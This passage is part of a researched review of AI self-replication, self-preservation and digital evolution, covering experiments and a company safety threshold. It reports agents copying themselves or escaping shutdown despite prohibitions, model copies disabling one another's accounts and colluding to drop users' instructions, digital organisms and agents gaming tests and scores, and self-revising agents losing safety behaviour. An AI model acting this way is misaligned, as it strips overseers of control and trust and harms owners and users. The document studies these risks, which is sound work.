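The instructions also make survival the obvious aim. They don't explicitly order the agent to survive, but they say that it will die without energy and that it can "attack and kill" others to get some, and they give it no other task. The agent must also describe its "thoughts and feelings" at each step. A person given these rules would probably try to stay alive too, even without fearing for their life. The instructions probably also explain why some agents reproduced "spontaneously", since reproduction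 was on the list of permitted actions.

A second test gave the agents a competing aim, which was to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps. Nearly all the models complied every time when the path was safe. Compliance dropped from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku when poison lay in the way and the agents were warned that stepping on it would soon kill them. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied in every trial.

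This is a better design because survival conflicts with the task, though only partly. A dead agent can't collect treasure, so an agent that cared only about the treasure might also hesitate to enter the poison. To separate the two motives, the researchers would need a task that the agent completes by dying, or one that counts as done even if the agent dies on the way. Some of the stronger models were willing to enter the poison, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training on human writing gives every model a strong survival instinct.

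### Copying under threat of termination

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025, revised April 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves without an explicit instruction. They gave each of 21 models ten trials in each of two settings, counting some models twice (with and without extended reasoning). The agents worked in Kubernetes, widely used software that starts, stops and restarts programs across many machines. Adding copies of a program, called replicas, is one of its ordinary functions.

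In the first setting, the agent was a service receiving too many requests, and it had to bring the load back to a healthy level. Adding a few copies was the right solution. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both solved the problem in every trial, so the success rate alone doesn't show how they differed. Claude made 20 copies in total and never exceeded the number needed, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded it every time.

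The second setting added the threat of an automatic process that kept shutting down copies of the agent's service to save resources. The researchers measured whether the agent added copies or "escaped" by setting up a separate deployment that the process would not shut down. Eighteen of the 21 models added at least one copy in some trial, and seven escaped at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in seven of ten trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies over its ten trials but escaped in only two.

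Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure, but the instructions they gave the agents undermine this reading. They gave each agent the "primary mission" of keeping its service continuously available, warned it that services might be scaled down, and told it to take "appropriate measures" if that happened. They also counted an escape as completing the task. No instruction mentioned copying, but an agent that copied itself was doing what its owner had asked in almost the only way available. The more useful finding is how often agents made far more copies than they needed, which could harm an owner even if the agent had no survival drive.

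A smaller comparison comes closer to isolating the role of survival. The researchers returned to the overloaded service and forbade the agent to use any of the cluster's resources. In a second version, they also told the agent that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed.

| Model | Original task | Copying forbidden | Copying forbidden, shutdown for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
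| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without extended reasoning | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The figures count the trials in which the agent copied itself. After the threat, o4-mini did so in only one more trial, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a worrying disregard for limits. The prohibition had a large effect on two models, while the threat had almost no effect on any. Claude Sonnet 4's result is more troubling, because it kept adding copies in every trial despite the rule. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write in the text that the Claude models stopped completely. Two models ignored the rule with or without the threat, so fear of shutdown does not explain their disobedience.

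The laboratory has since made this kind of test part of its regular risk assessment. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a replication scenario with persistent termination threats to its assessment of models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The stated aim is to identify "survival-driven behaviors". A test can do that only if the assigned task gives the agent no other reason to stay running.

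### Copies that locked one another out

Agents can show most of the outward signs of self-preservation when nobody has threatened them. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) described an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine, had to rewrite the same program on a fourth machine. Each had orders to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and watched each episode for four hours.

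All the models soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. The copies disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly killed the others' processes, and disguised their own programs to protect them. In many runs one copy won by locking the others out.

These copies were defending their work, which the others kept undoing. Zeal for the task and orders that were clear to each copy but contradicted one another explain this well. A drive to preserve the model would have given a copy no reason to attack its own duplicates, though the experiment can't rule out a drive to preserve only the running process. Role-play is also less likely than in the blackmail scenario, because rewriting a program is routine work and the instructions contained no villain. A security team that found disabled accounts and disguised processes would therefore be wrong to infer that an agent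 feared for its existence, but it would still have lost control of the machine.

Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of runs with the newer Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the copies realised that the others had conflicting orders and no hostile intent, then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation to agents not considering the others' goals, and warns that more capable models are not reliably more restrained. Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, and they could do so faster.

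The owners had not always asked for a truce either. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 copies held a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest program. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, as the agents had agreed among themselves.

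## What evolving computer programs have shown

Programs far too simple to have goals can come to evade a limit if they copy themselves with errors and some copies leave more descendants than others. Researchers who study shutdown ask what an agent was trying to achieve, a question that doesn't apply to these programs. Artificial-life researchers have run such programs since about 1990.

### Three conditions for natural selection

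*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) quotes Richard Lewontin's 1970 summary of the process, which may be the most cited one. In simplified form, its three conditions are variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, the same as in the Darwinian definition of life. The table applies them to three cases.

| | Variation | Inheritance | Unequal reproduction | Result |
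|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file copied exactly | no | yes | only by luck | more copies, no change |
| Worm with random changes | yes | yes | yes | mostly broken worms |
| Bus timetable in a genetic algorithm | yes | yes | yes, by the planner's score | better timetables |

Ordinary worms and viruses change only when somebody rewrites them. A worm programmed to copy itself with random errors would meet all three conditions but might still not improve, because nearly any random change to real machine code breaks the program. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, calls such code "brittle". Despite this brittleness, Ray ran his evolving programs only on a simulated computer, partly because a virus that kept changing on real machines could be hard to eradicate.

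The timetable also meets the conditions, but the genetic algorithm does all the copying, so the evolution ends when the planner stops the algorithm. A worm copies itself, so if one evolved, its evolution couldn't be stopped this way.

### Parasites in Tierra

Ray, a biologist, called his simulated computer Tierra. Its memory held 60,000 instructions, and he started it with one self-copying program of 80 instructions. Ray set no goal for the programs, which took turns receiving a small slice of processor time. Tierra occasionally flipped a bit at random, and when the memory was about 80% full, it began deleting programs, generally the oldest and the most error-prone.

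The ancestor copied itself by finding the markers at its beginning and end, working out its length from them, reserving that much memory and running a copying routine. The descendants developed as follows:

1. One flipped bit could make the marker in front of the copying routine look like the end marker. A program with this error took its length to be 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the routine. Tierra let programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it, and the short offspring reproduced by running a neighbour's routine. They were parasites. When they became too common, many had no host nearby and died, and the hosts recovered.
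2. Some programs of 79 instructions were immune to these parasites. A parasite of 51 instructions later got around the immunity.
3. Hyper-parasites appeared. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and length, and from then on the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct.
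4. The survivors were closely related, and some shrank to 61 instructions by relying on similar neighbours to complete their copying. Cheats of 27 instructions then settled between them and took over their processor time.

Ray had written the ancestor to debug the simulator and designed none of these strategies into it. "I had no idea," he told the University of Delaware Messenger. The Messenger reported that the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

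The parasites also show a weakness in testing programs one at a time. A 45-instruction parasite cannot copy itself when alone, so it would appear harmless in an isolated test, although it multiplies quickly among other programs.

### Complex abilities in Avida

Most of these strategies made programs shorter. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used a similar system, Avida, to study how evolution builds something complicated. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions that could only copy themselves. Programs received extra processor time for performing any of nine logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they match.

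EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations produced more different programs on average. The simpler operations had served as stepping stones, but no particular one was essential. When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two of them, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 other populations.

In 19 of the 23 successful populations, the first program that could perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation. Lenski and colleagues examined one of these programs and found that EQU depended on 35 of its 60 instructions, nearly all of which its ancestors already had. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had destroyed a simpler ability and cut the program's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that earlier mutation, the program could no longer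 perform EQU.

The ability to perform EQU appeared complete in one generation, so someone watching these populations only for that ability would have had no warning. The simpler operations would have been a better sign, because every program that gave rise to EQU had a parent that could already perform at least four of them.

### Self-copying programs from random code

In Tierra and Avida, people wrote the ancestor program. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested in *Computational Life* (2024) whether self-copying programs could arise without a human-written ancestor. They filled a simulated world with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each and included no rule that rewarded copying. The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran them as one program that could overwrite any part of itself, and separated them again.

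Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds, and about as often without random mutation. In shorter runs of 128 rounds, self-copying programs took over only 3 times in 1,000, so they had rarely been present from the start. The researchers concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

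Some of the same researchers have since revised this conclusion. The 2024 study detected self-copying programs mainly when they took over, whereas Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) could test each program directly in *BFF*.

| How the programs arose | Programs tested before one copied itself (average) |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
| Completely random bytes | 29 million |
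| Random bytes, about half of them working instructions | 450,000 |

Well-chosen random strings produced self-copying programs sooner than interaction did. But a self-copying program needs interaction to spread, because it can spread only by overwriting other programs.

Self-copying programs can arise by chance here because the programming language allows them to be very short. In another language, SUBLEQ, the shortest one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose in billions of executions. When they added one by hand, its copies often took over quickly. Nothing as complicated as an AI agent will arise from random bytes, but the SUBLEQ result shows that a replicator too unlikely to arise by chance can still spread once somebody has built it.

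### Organisms that passed the test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. The anecdote most relevant to control comes from Charles Ofria, who also worked on the Avida study. His digital organisms copied themselves faster if they performed certain tasks, and he wanted to stop their copying rate from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

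The copying rate stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms now stopped copying whenever they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then varied the test inputs to match those of the normal environment, but the copying rate kept rising. The organisms had begun to perform the useful tasks at random, and one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

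Random mutation and the test itself produced this result, without any organism intending to deceive him. Suppose that 1,000 mutants copy faster than their parents, and that one of them by chance has a fault that halts it on the test inputs. The test deletes the other 999. The survivor passes on both its speed and its fault, and its descendants soon outnumber the slower organisms.

The same thing could happen to a developer who repeatedly tests variants of an agent, discards those that misbehave and builds the next generation from the rest. Any variants that misbehave only outside the test would pass. Some language models already behave better when they detect a test, though that may have other causes. Ofria's solution suggests watching what agents do in ordinary operation, where there is no separate test for them to detect.

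In other cases from the collection, an algorithm did the copying and chose the winners by a score:

- GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a sorting program. The evolved version always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.
- In another GenProg experiment, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, which gave it and every other candidate a perfect score.
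- When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.
- Researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close. The arm evolved movements that struck a box in just the right way to force the gripper open and grasp it.

Ray believed that artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection, because the researcher decides in advance what counts as success. He may be right, but these cases show that artificial selection can be creative enough to get around a limit. They do not show how often this happens, since Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions because they were surprising. In many cases, the researchers fixed the loophole once they noticed it.

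### The error threshold

Evolution needs copying errors, but too many of them destroy a lineage. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, multiply the number of offspring by the fraction without mutations to get what they call the replacement rate. If a program has L instructions and each has a probability u of being miscopied, the rate is

R = w × (1 − u)^L,

where w is the number of offspring per parent that would survive if copying were perfect. If every error is fatal, the lineage lasts only while R is at least 1. This limits its length to roughly (ln w)/u instructions, so a program ten times as long needs copying that is ten times as accurate.

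The example below assumes two surviving offspring per parent. The first three rows use the error rate that Lenski and colleagues used for substitutions in Avida.

| Instructions | Errors per instruction | Copies without errors | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0025 | 88% | 1.76 |
| 277 | 0.0025 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 37% | 0.73 |
| 400 | 0.00025 | 90% | 1.81 |

With 400 instructions and the higher error rate, the lineage shrinks by about 27% each generation. Real programs can be longer or tolerate more errors than this suggests, because many errors do no harm. One of the first Avida programs to perform EQU had 356 instructions.

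Two of Ray's communities probably died in this way. Their programs had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, while the error rate stayed the same. Ray suggested that their genomes had "melted".

Bull and colleagues call this limit the extinction threshold. They use "error threshold" for the point at which a lineage loses to a rival that has fewer offspring but loses a smaller share of them to errors. If one type has three offspring and errors spoil 60% of them, its replacement rate is 1.2. If another has two offspring and errors spoil 30% of them, its rate is 1.4. The second type wins, although either could survive alone.

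Living things face the same limit. *Viral quasispecies* (Domingo and Perales, 2019) reports that one well-studied RNA virus makes about one error per 10,000 letters copied, and that other RNA viruses have comparable rates. Some antiviral treatments are meant to raise the rate enough to drive the virus extinct. An AI model's weight file is far longer than any of these genomes, but computers copy files almost perfectly, so copying errors do not limit how far it can spread.

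### Differences between these programs and AI agents

Ray's ancestor program had 80 instructions and the self-copying programs in *Computational Life* fitted into 64 bytes, whereas a large model's weights can take up a terabyte. Small programs have relatively few places where an error can do damage, and a computer can try millions of them with little computation.

Their worlds also made evolution easy. Ray designed Tierra's language so that programs would still work after more of their mutations. It had only 32 instructions, and programs found pieces of code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. Ordinary software lacks this tolerance. When Hintze had a small language model reproduce by writing out Python code, every copying error in the first version was fatal.

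The largest difference between these programs and AI agents is speed. The Tierra ancestor needed 839 instructions to make its first copy, which took about a quarter of a second of processor time on Ray's laptop. The Avida populations ran for the equivalent of nearly 16,000 generations of their ancestor. In Palisade Research's tests, an AI agent took 30 to 60 minutes to copy a model to another machine. At that rate, as many generations would take about one to two years. A population of 3,600 agents, each on a rented machine at $48 a day, would cost about $173,000 a day.

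These figures apply to improvements that come from random errors. An agent that can read and edit its own files could make changes on purpose and might need far fewer generations.

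## Whether language models can evolve

Selection cannot act on exact copies of a weight file because they are identical, but language models could still evolve if they reproduced inexactly or if other parts of the agent varied. Hintze tested several inexact ways of reproducing, and other researchers have built agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory and tools.

### Models that train their offspring

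Hintze's models pass on a text, which plays the part of DNA. Each generation goes through the same steps:

1. A program called "the box" gives a model a fixed prompt, and the model writes out the text.
2. The box runs the text as a computer program, which creates a new model and trains it to write out the same text.
3. The box prompts the new model, and the cycle repeats.

The text is the description in von Neumann's scheme. A language model picks each character at random from weighted options, so it occasionally picks a wrong one, and these errors produce variation. The box stops models from reading one another's files, so none can reproduce by copying weights instead.

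The first text, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for the study, was 1,791 bytes long and built a network of about 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring texts were exact copies. These counts give an estimate of the error rate. If the model miscopies each byte with probability u, independently of the others, the expected share of exact copies is (1 − u)^1791. Setting this equal to 43/60 gives

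u = 1 − (43/60)^(1/1791) ≈ 0.00019,

or about 1.9 errors per 10,000 bytes. Sixty copies are a small sample, and errors may come in clusters, so the figure is rough. If every error were fatal and each parent had two offspring, the error threshold would limit a text copied at this rate to about 3,700 bytes.

All 17 inexact copies failed. One of them saved its new model under a filename that the box did not look for. To see whether offspring could inherit a harmless error, Hintze added comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. In one copy the word "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of that copy's offspring had the same mistake.

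Other language models could write such a text. Five of nine leading models wrote one when told the box's rules, as did two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally succeeded. Opus 5.5 wrote the study's texts while working as a coding assistant, but when Hintze asked it for one directly, Anthropic's content filter blocked the request.

### What selection improved and what it lost

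To find out whether selection could improve such a model, Hintze started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier, only 5.5% of whose offspring were exact copies. The copier's text included 48 lines of simple arithmetic that set the network's size, learning rate and other features, so a mutation could change how well the model copied without breaking the program. Each model received the same amount of computation and used whatever remained after its own training to produce offspring. Models that needed less computation for training had more offspring, and accurate copiers had more offspring that worked.

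After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. By the same calculation as before, the error rate had fallen from about 11 per 10,000 bytes to about 0.3. Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two lines of arithmetic. As a result, one mutation widened the network and the other raised its learning rate. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both. This shows that selection can improve a language model's copying, but a single population can't show how reliably it does so.

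In an earlier experiment, Hintze chose parents by how quickly they trained, without checking that their offspring worked. One mutant saved nearly all the training time by barely training its model. It took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, but its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

Selection also did not protect traits it did not reward. One lineage carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, that had no effect on which models survived. The ancestor could answer questions about all of them, but after 300 steps its descendant could answer 84. Another lineage carried instructions for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones, and the best player became the next parent. This lineage played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one GPU, but in the process it damaged the part of its own program that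 produced useful mutations. A cautious habit in an AI agent might fade similarly over many generations if it did not help the agent's copies survive. This could not happen through exact copying of weights, which preserves all habits.

### Mutated weights and taught models

Training a new model in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried copying the weights and changing a few of them at random. The study ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, using the block game as the test. At every rate, average scores rose from 50% to no more than about 60% and then stalled. At the highest rate, most populations died out because mutations that broke the copying program accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

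Twelve populations stopped changing instead. Each had independently acquired a change that turned the line of the program that introduced mutations into a comment, which the computer skips, so every later copy was exact. Selection favoured this because most mutations are harmful, so a model that stops mutating leaves more working offspring. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero to prevent this, all 80 further populations died.

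Programs, unlike living things, can copy themselves perfectly, so Hintze concludes that evolution in self-copying models may bring itself to an end. This conclusion is convincing for random mutation, but it applies less well to an agent that can deliberately edit its files, because such an agent can improve one part without changing the copying routine.

The last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a real language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model generated a large amount of text, and an untrained "child" network of the same design learned to imitate it by training on that text. After two to three days of training on one GPU, covering about two billion tokens, the child could also copy the text needed for reproduction almost perfectly. But on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, it scored only about a third as far above random guessing as its parent did.

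More training would help, but a curve fitted to the data levels off at about 41%. A straight line fits equally well, so this ceiling is uncertain. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more ability. Producing 100 better-trained child models would take about four and a half years on one consumer GPU. A company with many GPUs could train them in parallel, but that would not stop the loss of ability.

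For large models, this leaves one route that Hintze considers plausible but did not test. An agent could copy its weights exactly, then fine-tune the copy (train it a little further) on a collection of text that the agent also passes on. The copy would keep its parent's abilities but could still differ from it. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification", after the early theory that organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives.

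### What can vary while the weights stay fixed

An agent's behavior can change without new weights. Every other part of the agent is text or code that it may be able to edit, and its copies can inherit the edits.

| Part of the agent | A change that copies could inherit |
|---|---|
| Prompt | a new rule to act without asking for confirmation |
| Memory | a note that customers give good ratings after refunds |
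| Tools | a script that no longer removes private details by default |
| Scaffold | a routine that attempts each task several times and keeps the best answer |

Exact file copying helps an agent evolve because it preserves each change. These changes come from the agent's experience and its deliberate edits, so most of them need not be harmful, unlike most random changes.

Researchers often call an agent "self-evolving" if it revises its own memory, tools or instructions. But evolution by natural selection requires descendants, and a single agent that revises itself leaves none, so it is learning rather than evolving.

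*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that meets these conditions. It begins with one programming agent, whose weights never change, and keeps an archive of that agent's descendants. An agent from the archive examines its own failures on a set of programming problems, proposes an improvement and edits its own scaffold. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with higher scores or fewer children are more likely to become parents.

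The researchers ran this for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, the best agent solved 50% of the problems, compared with 20% for the original. Its ancestors had added more precise editing tools and a routine for comparing several attempts. Two of those ancestors had scored lower than their parents, much as the lineage that evolved EQU in Avida included a harmful mutation. When the researchers kept only the latest version instead of an archive, the agents improved less.

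The evolved scaffold also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% with it, against 19% with the original scaffold. A lineage of scaffolds could therefore survive a change of model and benefit from better weights that it did not produce.

The agents could rewrite their own code, but people still controlled how parents were chosen and how the archive was managed. Other systems leave more to the agent. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while working.

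Control over the selection rule did not guarantee the intended result. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would stop a model from pretending to have used a tool. In one reported case, an agent improved its score without solving the problem. This happened more often when the agents could see the code that checked for pretence, so the researchers hid that code. Hiding it is only a partial remedy, because Ofria's digital organisms had beaten a test they could not read.

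### Agents that become less safe as they learn

In several studies, agents became less safe while learning from ordinary work. These studies mostly follow single agents, so they do not show evolution in a population. But an agent that keeps whatever seems to have worked is selecting among its own habits, and its copies could inherit the habits it keeps.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let an agent work through software problems for three rounds and save summaries of its strategies. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this to 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt. It produced harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%. The weights did not change, so the difference came entirely from the added text.

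In February 2026, Liu and colleagues gave 11 newer models records of past cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. A customer-service agent, for example, might learn to offer refunds that nobody had authorised. In the customer-service cases, ten of the models behaved unsafely at least 90% of the time, compared with 10% or less without the records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never behaved unsafely, in customer service or the three other areas tested. The researchers designed the records to encourage the shortcut, so these rates show how easily a model can learn unsafe behaviour, but not how often one would in normal use.

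Claude's good result did not extend to tools. In a separate test, Claude went ahead with 86% of the online code repositories in which the researchers had planted malicious code. After they added a reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe, the figure dropped to 3%, but the same reminder barely helped some other models.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), the largest such study, compared agents that could revise their instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. The self-revising agents completed more tasks (47% against 36%), but failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the fixed agents failed none.

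The zero is misleading because the researchers had searched for tests that the fixed agent would pass and the self-revising agent would fail. Across all 3,435 candidate tests from this search, the self-revising agents failed 1,105 (32%) and the fixed agents failed 833 (24%). This difference is much smaller, and it may still be overstated because the search was designed to find failures by self-revising agents. Revised tools caused the most failures. One agent had written a tool that removed private information only on request, so later tasks exposed that information.

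Self-revision can also leave agents safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some rewrote the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers took one rewritten file, gave it to four models and tried 30 attacks that hide instructions in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often against all four models. Only one fewer attack succeeded against two of them, but the success rate against the weakest fell from 53% to 33%. Many popular posts on the site were about security, which may be why the agents became more careful.

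Two papers disagree about whether unsafe drift is inevitable. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that it follows from unrestricted self-revision, because safety training somewhat reduces reasoning ability and an agent that selects for performance will discard that training. The survey also cites work in which small losses accumulated until safe behaviour collapsed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes the weaker claim that selection can keep an unsafe change if nobody tests for the danger, even if usefulness and safety do not conflict in general. The Moltbook result and Claude's resistance to bad lessons fit the weaker claim better. They suggest that what an agent reads and what its owner checks can make it either safer or less safe.

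### Breeding by market success

Spore.fun was an experiment in breeding AI agents in which selection took place outside the laboratory. Its agents had their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts, and each issued a digital token that people could buy. Agents whose tokens did well could produce new agents with altered versions of their traits. Traders therefore influenced which agents reproduced, though the project's founders wrote the rules for breeding.

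A token's price depends heavily on attention, so this kind of selection favours agents that attract buyers, whether or not they are good at anything else. It also lets agents fund their own reproduction with money from people who have no responsibility for what the offspring do.

### Hendrycks's argument

The broadest case for worrying about evolution comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection will shape AI systems even if they never copy themselves, because people will copy some designs and abandon others. His argument has five premises:

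1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because their makers copy, adapt or imitate what exists.
3. Some designs will spread more than others.
4. Competition will be strong enough for this process to outweigh the intentions of careful developers.
5. Selfish agents will usually spread more than agents that put human interests first.

He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of them if they also become more intelligent than humans.

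The first three premises are already true, but they are also true of web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example of evolution outside biology. These premises are enough to show that selection happens but don't show that it is dangerous.

For the fourth premise, he describes companies that gradually stop supervising their agents because supervision is slow and the agents seldom seem to need it. Firms that keep supervising lose business to those that stop. Some firms also loosen the rules, since an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, and so will sometimes earn more. A few responsible developers cannot prevent this if their rivals' agents do better in the market.

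The fifth premise depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses the word as biologists do, for behaviour that spreads an organism's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the organism intends it. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense. He adds that the kinds of cooperation that evolve in nature, such as helping relatives or returning favours, are unlikely to protect humans from AI.

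But his definition of selfishness is too broad to support his conclusion. He writes that an AI which automates a task and puts someone out of work is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts as selfish an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems. A combine harvester that replaces farm workers would be selfish by the same standard. The success of labour-saving machines is good evidence that selfishness in this broad sense spreads, but a loss of control would require narrower forms of it, such as deceiving people or resisting removal.

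Hendrycks is more persuasive about particular traits. If two agents are equally useful and one is much harder to remove, a company that is cutting costs will probably remove the other. An agent that only appears useful can spread just as well as one that is useful. Neither case requires an agent to want anything, and both could happen with products that people choose freely.

### Who does the selecting

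The main objection to the argument is that developers and customers do the selecting. Evolution under human control can make a species more cooperative with people, as when breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that suited them. AI companies likewise discard models that behave badly.

Hendrycks accepts that people build and choose AI systems, but he replies that under competitive pressure they reward what they can see, which may differ from what they want. The evidence supports him on this point. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers wrote the selection rule themselves and still got an agent that gamed its score, and the fixed rule in Hintze's early experiment produced a sterile population. But these failures were easy to notice, and the researchers could change the rules. Hendrycks's browser example also supports the objection. Microsoft made Internet Explorer impossible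 to remove, and people still abandoned it when better browsers appeared.

The speed of evolution affects how much time people have to make such corrections. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. The Darwin Gödel Machine was much slower, producing 80 new agents in two weeks. Testing whether a new version is better takes much longer than editing a file. Faster models will shorten the testing, but an agent that skips it can't reliably keep the good changes.

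Researchers who study evolution also urge caution. Hendrycks quotes the evolutionary biologist Leslie Orgel's remark that "evolution is cleverer than you are". Hintze, who works at an evolution research centre, warns that replicators which evolve become species of their own and compete for resources. Hintze also asks any AI model that reads the paper not to make itself evolve. Hintze thinks competing lineages of large models are far off, and is more concerned about tiny models. The model that learned the block game needed little more than an hour on one GPU, and someone could select a similar model for its ability to exploit a security weakness.

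The objection about human selection is weak for agents that copy themselves without permission. Owners of infected computers influence which worms survive only by removing the ones they find. The Toronto worm rewrote its own code several times to get past security controls. If copies of such a worm inherit the changes, and the changed copies survive longer than the others, defenders will be selecting for worms they fail to detect.

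## Replication thresholds in company safety policies and in law

Some AI companies and lawmakers have tried to decide in advance when a model calls for stronger precautions, rather than wait until an agent is spreading. They set thresholds, which are levels of capability or behaviour at which a policy or law requires a stated response. Anthropic made self-replication a threshold in 2023, demoted it in 2024 and had no threshold for it by 2026. Its replacement, a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, covers a larger danger but has proved much harder to judge.

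### The threshold of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company loosely modelled the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level had rules for protecting a model's weights and for letting people use the model. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 and also wrote rules for the next level, ASL-3.

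A model could reach ASL-3 in either of two ways. It could substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, for example by helping people to make biological weapons. Or it could show "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. The scoring worked like this:

1. The list had five tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours.
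2. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.
3. It crossed the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, which means three out of five.

This threshold was easy to meet because, as in RepliBench, a model passed a task if any of its ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in only 10% of its attempts at each task would pass at least three of the five tasks about 77% of the time, if its results on the tasks are independent. Anthropic chose this lenient scoring because it reasoned that a little more work would probably make such a model far more reliable.

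The tasks measured replication only loosely. In one, the model had to write a simple worm that would spread an agent across a test network of nearly undefended machines. The worm sent its requests to Anthropic's servers, so it copied the agent's scaffold but not the model's weights. The other four tasks, such as adding a feature to a web program, involved no copying, so a model could cross the replication threshold without copying anything. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them.

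Safety training made no difference to the result, because a thief could remove it by fine-tuning the model for less than 1% of the original training cost. The policy therefore covered what a model could do, whether or not it would normally agree to do it.

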